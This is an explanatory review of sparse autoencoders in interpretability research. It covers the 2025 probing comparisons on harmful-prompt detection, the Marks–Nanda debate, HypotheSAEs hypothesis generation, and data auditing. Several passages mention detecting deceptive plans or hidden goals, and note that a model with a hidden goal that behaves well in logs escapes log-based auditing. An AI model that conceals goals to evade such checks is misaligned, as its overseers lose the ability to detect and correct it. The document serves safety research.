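# Safety uses of sparse dictionaries after the 2025 reassessment

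## What sparse dictionaries are and what the 2025 tests found

A sparse dictionary is a tool for reading the internal activity of a neural network. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and the individual numbers mean little to a person. The dictionary rewrites each list as a sum of a few parts, chosen from thousands or millions, in the hope that each part stands for something a person can name, such as French text or legal language. The best-known kind is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. From 2023 on, a large share of the work in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what goes on inside trained networks, focused on SAEs. Much of the motivation was AI safety. If researchers could list the concepts active in a model, they might catch a deceptive plan or a hidden goal that does not show in its answers.

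In early 2025, several groups compared SAEs with much simpler methods on practical tasks, and the simpler methods mostly did better. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had trained and published its own family of SAEs, announced that March that it would put less work into them, but named some uses it still considered promising. Researchers disagree about what the tests measured, and therefore about how strongly the negative results count against SAEs.

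### From activations to features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. After every layer, the token is represented by a vector of numbers called its activation. Interpreting an activation one coordinate, or "neuron", at a time works badly because a single neuron tends to respond to many unrelated things.

The usual explanation starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model encodes a concept as a direction in activation space. A token's activation is then roughly a weighted sum of the directions of the concepts present. Superposition is the further idea that a model uses more of these directions than the space has dimensions. A 768-dimensional space has room for only 768 directions at right angles to each other but for a great many more that are nearly at right angles, and the overlap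 does little harm as long as few concepts are present at once. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark of artificial activations, packs 16,384 directions into 768 dimensions, and the average direction has a cosine of only about 0.15 with its closest neighbour.

An SAE tries to work back from the sum to the parts. It has an encoder, which turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths f, and a decoder, which turns f back into an approximation of x:

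f = ReLU(W_e x + b)

x̂ = W_d f + c

Here W_e and W_d are matrices, b and c are constant offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The list f is usually much longer than x. Each entry of f, together with the matching column of W_d, is a feature: the column gives its direction and the entry gives its strength on this input. (Many papers call a feature a "latent".) Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make the following loss small, averaged over millions of activations:

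L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the sum of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the K largest strengths. Training an SAE requires neither a list of concepts nor labelled examples.

A toy case with two dimensions and three features shows the method and its drawback. The three feature directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), evenly spaced around a circle, and they stand for French, cooking and law. The encoder uses the same directions, with b and c at zero and λ at 0.1. Ordinary French prose might produce the activation (2, 0). Multiplying by W_e gives 2, −1 and −1, and ReLU sets the negatives to zero, so f is (2, 0, 0). The decoder returns 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0), the original activation. The loss is 0 for the error plus 0.2 for the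 penalty.

A French recipe, with French at strength 2 and cooking at strength 1, has the activation (1.5, 0.87). The encoder gives 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so f is (1.5, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is (1.5, 0). The squared error is about 0.75 and the loss about 0.9. Cooking is missing from f because the French direction points partly away from the cooking direction and cancels it out. A real SAE does better because it has far more dimensions and its encoder is tuned separately from its decoder during training. But it still loses some information, and any method that uses only f lacks that information.

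The features come without names. A common way to label one is to show a second language model some texts on which the feature is strong and some on which it is weak, and ask what the strong ones share. These labels can be wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that picked out Italian subjects almost perfectly but had the automatic label "names of researchers and scientific authors".

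The term "sparse dictionary" covers the SAE and two related methods that share its basic form, the transcoder and the crosscoder. A transcoder predicts a layer's output from the layer's input, so it can replace the layer. A crosscoder fits one dictionary to the activations of several layers or several models at once.

The main alternative to sparse dictionaries is the linear probe, a much simpler method. A linear probe is a linear classifier on activations. It multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the results, and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples. In the toy case, a probe with weights (0, 1) would separate the French recipe from the French prose because it takes x as input, not f. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. It is often the difference between the average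 activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a known flaw to test whether a detection method finds it.

### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Nobody has a true list of the concepts inside a language model to check an SAE's features against, so Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind judged SAEs by their usefulness on a task instead. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already make something possible on a task that could be described without mentioning interpretability. They chose detecting harmful intent in a user's prompt and published the result in March 2025.

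The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a collection of dangerous requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. To make the task harder, the team wrapped some harmful prompts in jailbreaks, which are texts meant to stop a model from refusing, and labeled them "harmful" whether or not the jailbreak worked. It also turned some harmful-looking texts into innocent requests, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained.

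The team cared most about performance out of distribution, meaning on data unlike the training data. To test it, they took prompts from other sources, including a set that sounds toxic but is not, and used two jailbreaks and two innocent wrappers that were not in the training set. For example, a classifier might train on a "cocky genius" role-play and an attack suffix of machine-made gibberish, then be tested on an "evil confidant" persona. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples, and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples.

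The team had reason to expect SAEs to do well here. An ordinary probe is dense, meaning it can put weight on every coordinate, so it can pick up accidental patterns in the training data. A probe limited to one or a few features would have to rely on the concepts that matter. It might be slightly less accurate on familiar data, but it should generalize better to unfamiliar data.

The dense linear probe generalized better than the probes on SAE features. The probes used activations at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, and were measured by AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. The dense probe reached 1.0 in training and validation and 0.999 out of distribution. Probes on a single SAE feature could not fit the training set. Five features closed most of the gap with the dense probe, and about twenty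 were enough to fit the training set and do well on new prompts of the same kind, but these probes did distinctly worse on the held-out jailbreaks and sources.

One possible reason for the SAEs' poor results was their training data. DeepMind's published SAEs for its chat model had been trained on web-style text in chat formatting, but never on the model's own replies. The team therefore trained new SAEs on real chat data and also fine-tuned the old ones on it. Both helped about equally, but fine-tuning closed only about half of the gap to the dense probe. The team also fitted a linear probe to the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of x. With the original SAEs, this lowered performance by 0.0018 on familiar test data and by 0.048 out of distribution, so the reconstruction had lost some of the information the dense probe relied on, much as happened with cooking in the toy case.

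The team had used SAE features to find and remove accidental formatting differences between HarmBench and Alpaca, so the dense probe's strong performance was partly due to the SAE it outperformed.

The sparse probes generalized poorly, but the reason is less clear. Smith and colleagues suggested three possible explanations. First, harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, so even a perfect dictionary would have struggled. Second, it might be such a combination, but the SAEs had learned the component concepts imprecisely or missed some of them. Third, the dictionary might contain accidental patterns as readily as real ones, so limiting the number of features would not protect against them. They guessed that the cause was a mixture of these. The first explanation would be a problem for SAEs in general, while better training might fix the second.

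The team also based its decision on other negative results from probing, steering, and making models forget dangerous knowledge, and it found the successes few and somewhat contrived. It concluded that the field had probably over-invested in SAEs, but said they were not useless. It saw promise in some uses other than classification. The "signs of life" it listed included "potential usefulness in auditing models, and hypothesis generation about labelled text datasets", and it was keenest on "exploratory debugging of mysterious failures or phenomena in models".

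### The same question on 113 datasets

Results from a single task can mislead, and a dense probe detected harmful intent so well that there was almost no room for improvement. Kantamneni and colleagues, a group that overlapped with the DeepMind team, gathered 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, including whether a headline made the front page, whether one sentence follows logically from another, and whether a named athlete plays basketball. They then tried conditions in which an ordinary probe ought to struggle, cutting the training set to as few as two examples, skewing the classes to 5 per cent against 95, flipping up to half of the labels at random, and testing on a different kind of text from the training text.

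Reporting the best test score from a hundred SAE probes would make SAEs look good by luck. So the group imagined a practitioner with a "quiver" of methods, who tries each on validation data and then uses the one that scores best. The quiver held five baselines on raw activations, from logistic regression to a small neural network. The group tested whether adding SAE probes to the quiver raised the practitioner's test score.

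Adding SAE probes to the practitioner's options did not improve performance. With plenty of clean, balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. With scarce data or skewed classes, there was no meaningful gain at any setting. Validation data is a poor guide when labels are noisy or the test text differs from the training text, so in those cases the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, which did better on average. They fixed the layer where the baselines did best, which slightly disadvantages SAEs, but this seems unlikely to explain the lack of improvement.

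In one of the failures, the task was to detect whether a text contained the phrase "living room". One feature did this with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the group translated the test texts into French. The feature responded more strongly to the English phrase than to any of fifteen translations, and did not respond to the French one. Someone who saw it labelled "mentions of living rooms" would have expected it to work on the French texts. The group also tried removing features that a language model judged irrelevant to the task, in case accidental patterns were causing the loss. That recovered a few hundredths of AUROC on two of three tasks and hurt on the third, so most of the loss seems to have come from features that were on topic but narrower than they looked.

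Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported that SAE probes were slightly better than ordinary probes at detecting biology-related misuse when the SAE probes could use each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Most probes in the 113-task study used only the last token, and in that setting SAE probes won on 2.2 per cent of datasets. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the SAE probes use the whole prompt, the figure rose to 19.6 per cent. It fell to 8.7 per cent when the baseline could also use the whole prompt, through a small attention mechanism that learns how much weight to give each token, so much of the apparent advantage had come from using more of the text.

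Newer SAE designs did not help much either. Performance trended slightly upward across eight architectures from 2023 and 2024, but the trend was too small to distinguish from noise. The group cautioned that probing is a proxy for usefulness, and that even a basis of true features might give only a mild advantage over a good probe.

### Does a bad probe mean a bad dictionary?

An online dispute over that last concession began within days of DeepMind's announcement. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued that sparse probing does not test how well an SAE decomposes activations. Even if an SAE broke activations perfectly into concepts people understand, with nothing missing, sparse probes on its features might generalise no better than a dense probe. In Marks's view, the experiments instead tested the idea that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few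 sensible concepts. That idea may be false without SAEs being at fault.

Marks also thought the lesson applied more widely. Marks does not count a linear probe used only as a classifier as interpretability, because it involves no human understanding of the model. In Marks's view, when such a probe beats an SAE, the result shows that the task didn't need interpretability. Marks's later essay, *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, offers the rule of thumb that standard machine learning will usually work best when a problem is plainly visible in a model's behaviour and there is data on it. Labelled harmful prompts are an especially clear case.

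Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team and is an author of both studies, gave two answers to the objection. The first was that the probing result was only one reason for the change of mind, along with the failures on other tasks and a growing list of known defects, such as features that merge concepts or leave them out. The second was that if SAEs are to be justified by their usefulness, they should be useful on things people care about, such as harmful intent. Nanda would have been content with a close second place, but he took the large gap to mean that the SAE had failed to supply the right concept, "whether because harmful intent isn't a true concept, or because our SAEs suck".

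Marks and Nanda were partly answering different questions. Marks is right that a dictionary could in principle be faithful to the model and still contain nothing that matches what a human labeller means by harm. But Nanda's reply is enough for someone who wants a harm detector, because a faithful dictionary that lacks the concept is no use to them.

Researchers can check whether current SAEs are faithful by using artificial data, where they chose the true features themselves. In one such test, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found that SAEs recovered only 9 per cent of the true features. None of the designs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained recovered the features perfectly. Their benchmark also reproduced the weak probing results seen in real models, even though they had built every concept as a clean direction.

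*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) also studied Marks's imaginary perfect dictionary experimentally, generating activations from known concepts and testing on combinations of those concepts that had never occurred in training. Superposition can bend the boundary between two classes, so that a linear probe that made no errors in training fails on the new combinations. The paper calculates that with a million concepts, of which 100 are active at once, a nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions to recover which ones are active, and a linear method needs about 20,000. A typical model has around 4,096 dimensions.

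Given the true dictionary, a standard sparse-coding algorithm recovered the concepts almost perfectly on the new combinations. This algorithm solves a new optimisation problem for each input, whereas an SAE makes a single pass through a fixed encoder. The same algorithm did not close the gap when it used a dictionary learned by an SAE, because the learned directions were substantially wrong.

This result is some evidence against Marks's guess, since a perfect dictionary did beat a linear probe out of distribution. But the experimenters defined their labels by the underlying concepts, which guaranteed that the dictionary contained what had to be detected. Whether any real dictionary contains harmful intent is still in dispute. The artificial data do support the less favorable of Nanda's two alternatives, that current SAEs miss or distort a good deal, even when the data are designed to suit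 them.

Many people had valued SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety", a plan to list every feature in a model and check that none is dangerous. That plan needs a complete and accurate dictionary, and Marks conceded that its supporters had to revise their expectations substantially. Marks had never expected so much from SAEs, and was happy to treat one as a fancy clustering tool loosely connected to the model's mechanisms. On that view, the vague picture an SAE gives may still be useful for the right problem.

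### Finding concepts and acting on them

In *Position*, a paper for the ICML machine learning conference, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) propose deciding when to use SAEs by whether a concept is the input or the output of the task. Probing and steering start with a named concept, which the method has to detect (probing) or make the model express (steering). SAEs tend to do worse than other methods on these tasks. The paper cites an evaluation by Wu and colleagues over 500 concepts, in which logistic regression and plain prompting beat SAEs at detection, and prompting and fine-tuning beat them at steering. In other tasks, the concept is the output. For example, a researcher might have headlines with click counts and want to know what draws clicks, or have a model that does addition and want to know what it represents as it does so. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that SAEs do well on these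 tasks.

In this argument, an "unknown" concept can be a familiar one, as long as the researcher doesn't know what it predicts. For example, a researcher may understand surprise without knowing that it predicts the clicks.

They give two reasons for the pattern. The first is that an SAE's features hold no more information than the activation they came from, and in practice less, so there is little reason to use them for a classifier when labelled examples are available. But training a linear probe requires someone to say what to look for, while an SAE provides a long list of candidates. The second reason is that errors matter less in discovery. The "living room" feature that failed in French, for example, would still have been a good hint. Or suppose a feature for "protest" fires on only some of the headlines about protests. Its misses make it a faulty detector, but once a person has read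 its name, they can have all the headlines labelled for protest directly and check whether the link with clicks is real, without consulting the SAE again.

The distinction fits the 2025 results well, as expected, since Peng and colleagues drew it with those results in front of them. They also accept that positive results on known concepts are growing in number, and they do not rule out that SAEs will become competitive there. A harder problem is that even if SAEs are better at discovery than at detection, other methods may be just as good at discovery. For example, a language model can read a few hundred headlines and propose themes, and someone who suspects a model of odd behaviour can talk to it or search its training data.

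Some problems fall between the two groups, and Marks thinks these matter most. He attributes only about 35 per cent of the expected value of interpretability to finding problems nobody anticipated, and more to cases where people know what they are worried about but cannot get data that isolates it. In an example from Marks's earlier work, a classifier is trained to tell professors' biographies from nurses', but every professor in the training data is a man and every nurse a woman, so it learns to classify by gender. The researchers know which concept to remove, but they have no male nurses to train on. Marks and colleagues examined the features the classifier relied on, switched off those related to gender, and got a classifier of professions. Others then found that simply deleting the gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks took this as a sign that the task had been easier than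 it looked, but still believes that such shortcuts will fail on harder versions.

That episode follows a recurring pattern in work on sparse dictionaries, in which a dictionary produces an impressive result and then someone finds a simpler way to get it. *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, another essay by Marks, proposes crediting an insight when it solves a problem, even a toy one, that no one else can solve. Judging a claimed use therefore requires asking what the dictionary found, what the best simpler method found on the same problem, and whether anybody needed the dictionary. The first two are on record if the researchers ran the comparison, but the third takes some judgement. Kantamneni and colleagues more than once matched an SAE's discovery with a plain probe, but they already knew from the SAE what to look for, which gave the probe an advantage.

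## Proposing hypotheses from labelled text

DeepMind's short list of promising uses included generating hypotheses about labelled text. The task is to take a collection of labelled texts, such as headlines with click rates or conversations marked as harmful, and produce plain sentences describing what in the texts correlates with the label. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) introduced the best-known SAE method for this, HypotheSAEs, a month before DeepMind's announcement. HypotheSAEs is one of the two main successes behind the argument that SAEs are better at discovering concepts than at acting on known ones. The same five people wrote the HypotheSAEs paper and the paper making that argument, so tests by other groups matter.

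### From texts to tested sentences

HypotheSAEs first turns each text into an embedding, a single vector that summarizes the whole text. Movva and colleagues used an OpenAI embedding model that returns 1,536 numbers per text. They then trained an SAE on the embeddings of the collection being studied, using the design that keeps only the K largest strengths. These SAEs are very small. The one for restaurant reviews had 1,024 features, of which 32 could be active on any one review, while the largest SAEs for language models have around ten million. Larger dictionaries have finer features, so a single feature for reviews that mention prices might be replaced by separate features for high and low prices.

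The second step picks out the features that predict the label. Let Z be a table with a row for each text and a column for each feature, and let y be the list of N labels. A lasso regression chooses a weight for each feature, collected in the list β, to minimize

(1/N)‖y − Zβ‖² + λ‖β‖₁

The penalty again pushes most of the weights to exactly zero. The researchers adjust λ until the number of features with nonzero weights equals the number of hypotheses they want, which was 20 in the main experiments. For yes-or-no labels, a logistic loss replaces the squared error.

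The method uses chat models only at this stage. GPT-4o proposes three names for each surviving feature in the usual way, based on ten texts that activate it strongly and ten that activate it weakly. The cheaper GPT-4o-mini then marks which of 200 texts contain each proposed concept, and the method keeps the name whose marks best match the feature's activations.

The final test uses only the features' names. GPT-4o-mini reads each held-out text and marks whether each of the 20 names applies. A regression then predicts the text's label from those marks. A hypothesis counts as significant if its weight differs from zero at p < 0.0025, which is the usual 0.05 divided by 20 to correct for testing 20 hypotheses.

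In the headlines data, for example, each item is a pair of headlines for the same Upworthy article, and the label records which one had the higher click rate. The website showed visitors different headlines at random. One feature was strong on a headline about a dog rescue that ended "What They Found Was A Big Surprise" and on another about a little girl who "stunned" people, but weak on one about cable packages. GPT-4o described the feature as a reference to being "surprised, shocked, or unprepared". On held-out pairs, headlines with this property won 16 percentage points more often than headlines without it, and the link remained significant when tested together with the other 19 hypotheses. Surprise is still a weak predictor, with an AUROC of 0.56 by itself, and all 20 hypotheses together reached only 0.69. The random assignment shows that the choice of headline affected clicks, but surprise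 might not be the reason, since surprising headlines may differ in other ways from the headlines they were paired with.

### A dictionary of the texts

The SAEs in DeepMind's test read the activations of the model that the researchers wanted to understand. The headlines study has no such model. Its embedding model only turns text into numbers, the clicks came from human readers, and the features describe how Upworthy headlines differ from one another. If the texts were a chatbot's replies, the features would describe the replies but would not show how the chatbot produced them.

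Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use the same approach, but with an existing SAE for Llama 3.3 70B instead of training a new one. They pass texts through Llama, the "reader" model, and record the highest activation each of the SAE's 65,536 features reaches in each text. The reader doesn't have to be the model that wrote the texts, so researchers can study the output of closed models whose activations they cannot see. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) also uses a dictionary trained beforehand on an outside corpus, which helps when a researcher has too few texts to train one.

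Doubts about whether SAEs are faithful to a model matter less here, since nobody is trying to explain the embedding model. But the method can only find what shows in the text. If a model has a hidden goal and behaves well in every logged conversation, the dictionary can't detect that goal from the logs.

### When the name does not fit

A feature can predict the label while its name does not. Movva and colleagues derive a limit on how much can go wrong. Define the separation S of a property as the difference between the average label of texts that have it and the average label of texts that don't, ignoring the sign. For labels between 0 and 1,

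|S(name) − S(feature)| ≤ (1 − m) / q

Here m measures how well the name and the feature agree. It is the smaller of two shares: the share of texts fitting the name on which the feature fires, and the share of texts on which the feature fires that fit the name. The value q is the smaller of the share of all texts that don't fit the name and the share on which the feature does not fire. If a feature has a separation of 0.20 and m and q are both 0.9, the name's separation is at least 0.20 − 0.11 = 0.09.

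The bound supports finding predictive features first and naming them afterwards, but it is too loose to replace a test. When m is 0.8, the bound permits a loss of at least 0.2, which is larger than the separations of 14 of the 15 significant headline hypotheses (0.16 or less).

Movva and colleagues used the restaurant reviews to measure how much a bad name matters. They generated ten names for each of 20 features and compared the best-fitting name with the worst. For one feature, the best-fitting name was about disputes over billing or refunds, and it explained 10 per cent of the variance in held-out ratings. The worst-fitting name was that the restaurant tried to respond to a problem or complaint, and it explained only 0.3 per cent and had no significant correlation with the rating. This misreading is natural because a review about a refund often describes what the manager did. The held-out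 test uses only texts that fit the name, so it would have rejected the bad name and missed the link between billing disputes and low ratings. The method therefore also checks the fit of several names before the test. For 17 of the 20 features, the better-fitting name was also more predictive.

The test does not check that a surviving name describes its feature, so a loose name that happens to predict the label will pass. This does little harm when the aim is a true statement about the texts, but it matters to anyone who wants to know what the feature responds to.

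### The original comparison

Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods. BERTopic is a topic model that clusters embeddings, and a language model then names the clusters. NLParam trains a small neural network to predict the label through a narrow layer, has a language model name the units of that layer, and revises the names over several rounds. HypoGeniC asks a language model for hypotheses based on labelled examples, then for new ones based on the examples that the current hypotheses get wrong.

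The data included 8,800 training pairs of headlines, 200,000 Yelp restaurant reviews with star ratings, and 114,000 excerpts from speeches in the 2005–07 US Congress, labelled by party. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses per dataset. Each dataset column in the table gives the number of significant hypotheses, followed by the predictive strength of all 20 together. Predictive strength is measured by AUROC for headlines and speeches, and by R², the share of variance explained, for reviews.

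| Method | Headlines | Yelp | Congress | Cost and time on Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15; 0.69 | 15; 0.76 | 15; 0.70 | $1.29; 18 minutes |
| BERTopic | 1; 0.62 | 12; 0.65 | 10; 0.64 | $0.19; 3 minutes |
| NLParam | 5; 0.66 | 11; 0.58 | 8; 0.65 | $69.92; 15 hours |
| HypoGeniC | 3; 0.65 | 12; 0.78 | 5; 0.68 | $11.02; 10 hours |

HypotheSAEs found 45 significant hypotheses out of 60, and the next best method found 24. It was also far cheaper than the two methods that use a language model throughout, even though those used only 20,000 of the speech excerpts. They call a language model for every training text, whereas an SAE scores a text on all its features at once. A version of HypotheSAEs that skips the check on names cost $0.15 and still found 14 significant hypotheses on the speeches.

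HypotheSAEs' lead in predictive strength is much smaller than its lead in counts. On Yelp, HypoGeniC predicted ratings slightly better, though partly with hypotheses that nearly restate the rating, such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience". HypotheSAEs' list contains repetitions, with several entries about rude staff. NLParam also produced the surprise hypothesis, as "an element of surprise", with a separation of 0.14. Both language-model methods found that questions lower the click rate. The SAE added a wider range of hypotheses, for example that pictures and stories about a woman's personal journey attract clicks and that environmental topics put readers off.

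The comparison was also somewhat unfair to HypoGeniC, which used GPT-4o-mini to propose its hypotheses while HypotheSAEs had GPT-4o to write its names.

BERTopic came closest to HypotheSAEs when the task was to find topics. In one test, the researchers gave a positive label to congressional bills on any of five subjects and checked whether each method could recover those subjects. HypotheSAEs matched the true labels slightly better (an F1 score of 0.67 against 0.65), but BERTopic's descriptions were closer to the true ones, so a dictionary may not be necessary for finding which subjects go with a label. On headlines, where tone and phrasing matter more, BERTopic found only one significant hypothesis.

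An earlier political science study had listed 300 short phrases that mark a speaker as Republican or Democrat. Counts of those phrases predicted party with an AUROC of 0.61, and adding 33 significant hypotheses from a longer run of HypotheSAEs raised this to 0.74.

### Later tests against language models

*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, S I and colleagues, 2026) describes ExperiGen, in which one language-model agent proposes a hypothesis and a second writes code to test it, choosing what to control for. The first agent then revises the hypothesis based on the result. With GPT-4o making the final predictions, ExperiGen had the highest accuracy on ordinary test data in all ten prediction tasks. HypotheSAEs was less accurate than HypoGeniC on eight of the ten and tied with it on another. It was also less accurate on eight tasks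 than GPT-4o prompted to reason step by step without hypotheses. On predicting which replies change a Reddit user's mind, ExperiGen scored 77.5 per cent, prompting without hypotheses 65, HypoGeniC 61 and HypotheSAEs 59.2.

Several things could explain the contrast with the 2025 results. Every method used the same open model, Qwen3-32B, to propose hypotheses, which removed HypoGeniC's handicap. Half of the tasks came from a benchmark with fewer than 1,000 examples per task, which may have been too few for HypotheSAEs because it has to learn its dictionary from the collection. HypotheSAEs beat HypoGeniC only on party prediction from 40,000 speeches, by 73.9 per cent to 72.6, though ExperiGen reached 79.4. A method can also achieve high accuracy with a few strong predictors, whereas the 2025 study put more weight on the number of distinct findings. But ExperiGen also produced two to four times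 as many significant hypotheses as the earlier methods. It is probably more expensive to run, since it runs a new experiment for every hypothesis and every revision.

Sengupta and colleagues also found a mistake that the held-out test cannot detect. HypotheSAEs' strongest sign of a Republican speaker was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", with a separation of 0.30. The phrase is procedural, and members of the majority party say it most. In the data, 95 per cent of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority, and the association reversed in sessions with a Democratic majority. The held-out speeches had the same imbalance as the training speeches, so the hypothesis passed. ExperiGen's first agent also proposed the hypothesis, but then flagged the session as a possible confounder and had it controlled for, and the effect vanished. Data scientists who reviewed the accepted hypotheses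 rejected fewer than 5 per cent of ExperiGen's and 20 to 25 per cent of those from earlier methods.

An SAE pipeline can also control for covariates that the researcher specifies. Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, built pairs of text collections from bill summaries, with known differences in three social-policy topics and three other topics. They asked each method for three hypotheses and scored how well these described the social-policy differences, from 0 to 1. Plain HypotheSAEs scored between 0.38 and 0.56, depending on how rare the social-policy texts were, while GPT-4.1, prompted directly with sample texts, scored between 0.06 and 0.33. But when the social-policy texts were rare, plain HypotheSAEs did about as well as GPT-4.1 naming the difference between two random sets of texts, which scored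 0.35 to 0.40. The plain method wasn't given the topics of interest, and larger differences in other topics crowded out the social-policy ones.

Xu and colleagues' remedy changes only the selection step. For each feature and label, they subtract the average within the text's group, then give rare groups more weight. This raised the scores to between 0.70 and 0.73, close to what GPT-4.1 achieved when shown examples of exactly the right contrast. Adding the same group labels to the direct prompt did not consistently improve the scores, even with the newer GPT-5.4. SAE features have an advantage over a prompt because they are fixed numbers, so ordinary statistical corrections work on them. The remedy assumes that a difference has the same direction in every group, so it would not suit a case like "unanimous consent". For differences that reverse between groups, Xu and colleagues offer a second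 variant, which scored 0.60 where the plain method scored 0.48. Both versions of the remedy require the researcher to think of the right grouping, which ExperiGen's agent did by itself.

The SAE method's lead over prompting has been less secure when the label is the name of the model that wrote the text. Jiang and colleagues compared different models' replies to the same prompts. Their SAE hypotheses identified larger differences on average than those from two language-model baselines, which cost two to eight times as much. They also found that LLaVA-Next, a model fine-tuned to handle images, inserted stray words such as "nobody" into its replies more often than the model it came from. Two months later, *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) reported that an improved language-model baseline did about as well as the SAE method and usually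 described the differences more abstractly. Neel Nanda is an author of both papers.

The SAE still seems to be better at finding rare patterns in large collections. Jiang and colleagues planted ten texts with unusual combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE found the combinations, while a language model given the whole collection found them in some orderings of the texts but not in others. On real text, the pairs of concepts that the SAE flagged were also more strongly linked than those from a language model or a topic model.

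Overall, the 2025 claim of better predictions has not held up against stronger language-model methods. Sparse dictionaries still have the advantages of low cost and the ability to score every text in a large collection on every feature.

### Safety questions with labels

AI developers have plenty of labelled text, and they might want to know what separates conversations flagged as harmful from the rest, requests a model refuses from those it answers, or jailbreaks that work from those that fail. Peng and colleagues suggest using SAEs for such audits, including to search for unknown concepts that bias a model's outputs. DeepMind's team had in effect already run one when it used SAE features to find the formatting differences between its harmful and harmless prompts.

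For flagged conversations, the steps would be the same as for headlines, with the flag in place of the clicks. If an automatic filter set the flags, the hypotheses would describe what triggers the filter, which may not be harm. That could still be useful, for instance if a dialect or medical vocabulary triggered it. A version of the "unanimous consent" problem is also likely. If most flagged conversations came through one customer's app, the wording of that app's standard prompt would predict the flag, even on held-out data. Grouping the conversations by customer, language and topic before selecting features would help if each group contained enough flagged cases.

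Safety researchers have one advantage over researchers who study Congress, because they can run the model again on different inputs. To test the hypothesis that a model is less likely to refuse requests framed as fiction, for example, they can write the same requests with and without the fictional frame and send both versions to the model.

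## Finding flaws and hidden preferences in training data

DeepMind's study of harmful prompts produced one success for SAEs, in cleaning the data. Smith and colleagues looked at which features best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, and one of the best was a feature for question marks. This led them to notice that only the harmless set contained questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions. A classifier could have scored well by looking for a question mark. The formatting differences the team removed included prompts ending in brackets.

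A linear probe trained on the original data would presumably have used the same giveaways, and its high score would have looked like success. The team wasn't sure it would have noticed the missing questions with linear probes alone, unless someone had read the prompts. But it thought it could plausibly have found the flaws with simpler methods, given more time, because Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar flaws elsewhere that way.

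This kind of check examines the data, so the SAE doesn't have to come from the model that will be trained on it. Smith and colleagues suggest using a model that already has published SAEs to look for problems in the data before training a larger model on it.

### Wrong labels and telltale full stops

Kantamneni and colleagues found flaws in two of their 113 datasets. One was CoLA, a collection of English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A single SAE feature that responded to ungrammatical text predicted the labels with an AUROC of 0.76, and many of its apparent mistakes were mistakes in the labels. The group had three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority disagreed with 25 per cent of the labels. In an earlier check, native speakers had disagreed with 13 per cent.

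Logistic regression on the raw activations could also pick out mislabelled sentences. On the sentences with wrong labels, the single SAE feature did considerably better than the regression, probably because the regression had learned from the bad labels while the SAE had learned its features without any labels. But the two methods were about equally accurate over the whole test set, so the feature must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences. The feature would help someone choose which sentences to recheck, but it could not replace the labels.

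The other dataset contained texts by people and by ChatGPT. A feature that fired mainly on punctuation told them apart with an AUROC of 0.82, because ChatGPT's texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. To see whether a plain probe would have revealed this, the group ran its logistic regression over 2.8 million tokens of the Pile, a large public text collection. The highest-scoring tokens were again punctuation.

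The SAE had suggested what to look for in both cases, but the Pile check is easy to run without that hint, and anyone who trains a probe could do it routinely. Its weakness is that a probe gives only one score, which combines everything the probe has learned. If a dataset has several flaws, the largest may hide the others, while an SAE lists them as separate features. SAEs are also convenient because public websites already have labels for many of their features.

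### What human raters reward

Developers commonly train chat models on human feedback. People choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to produce responses like the chosen ones. The developer usually doesn't know why people preferred a response. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) look for the reasons with a method similar to HypotheSAEs.

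They turn each response into an embedding and subtract one from the other, then train an SAE on the differences. The SAE has just 32 features, of which about four are active on any pair. It has no ReLU, so a feature can be negative. If a feature stands for emojis, a positive value means that response A uses them more, and a negative value means that response B does. GPT-5 proposes names for each feature from pairs on which it is strong. A smaller model then applies the names to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep a feature only if these judgements correlate significantly with its values. Finally, they fit a regression for each feature:

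P(A wins) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Raters often prefer longer answers, so without ℓ some features would seem to predict winning only because they track length. The weight β measures how the feature is associated with winning when responses are equally long.

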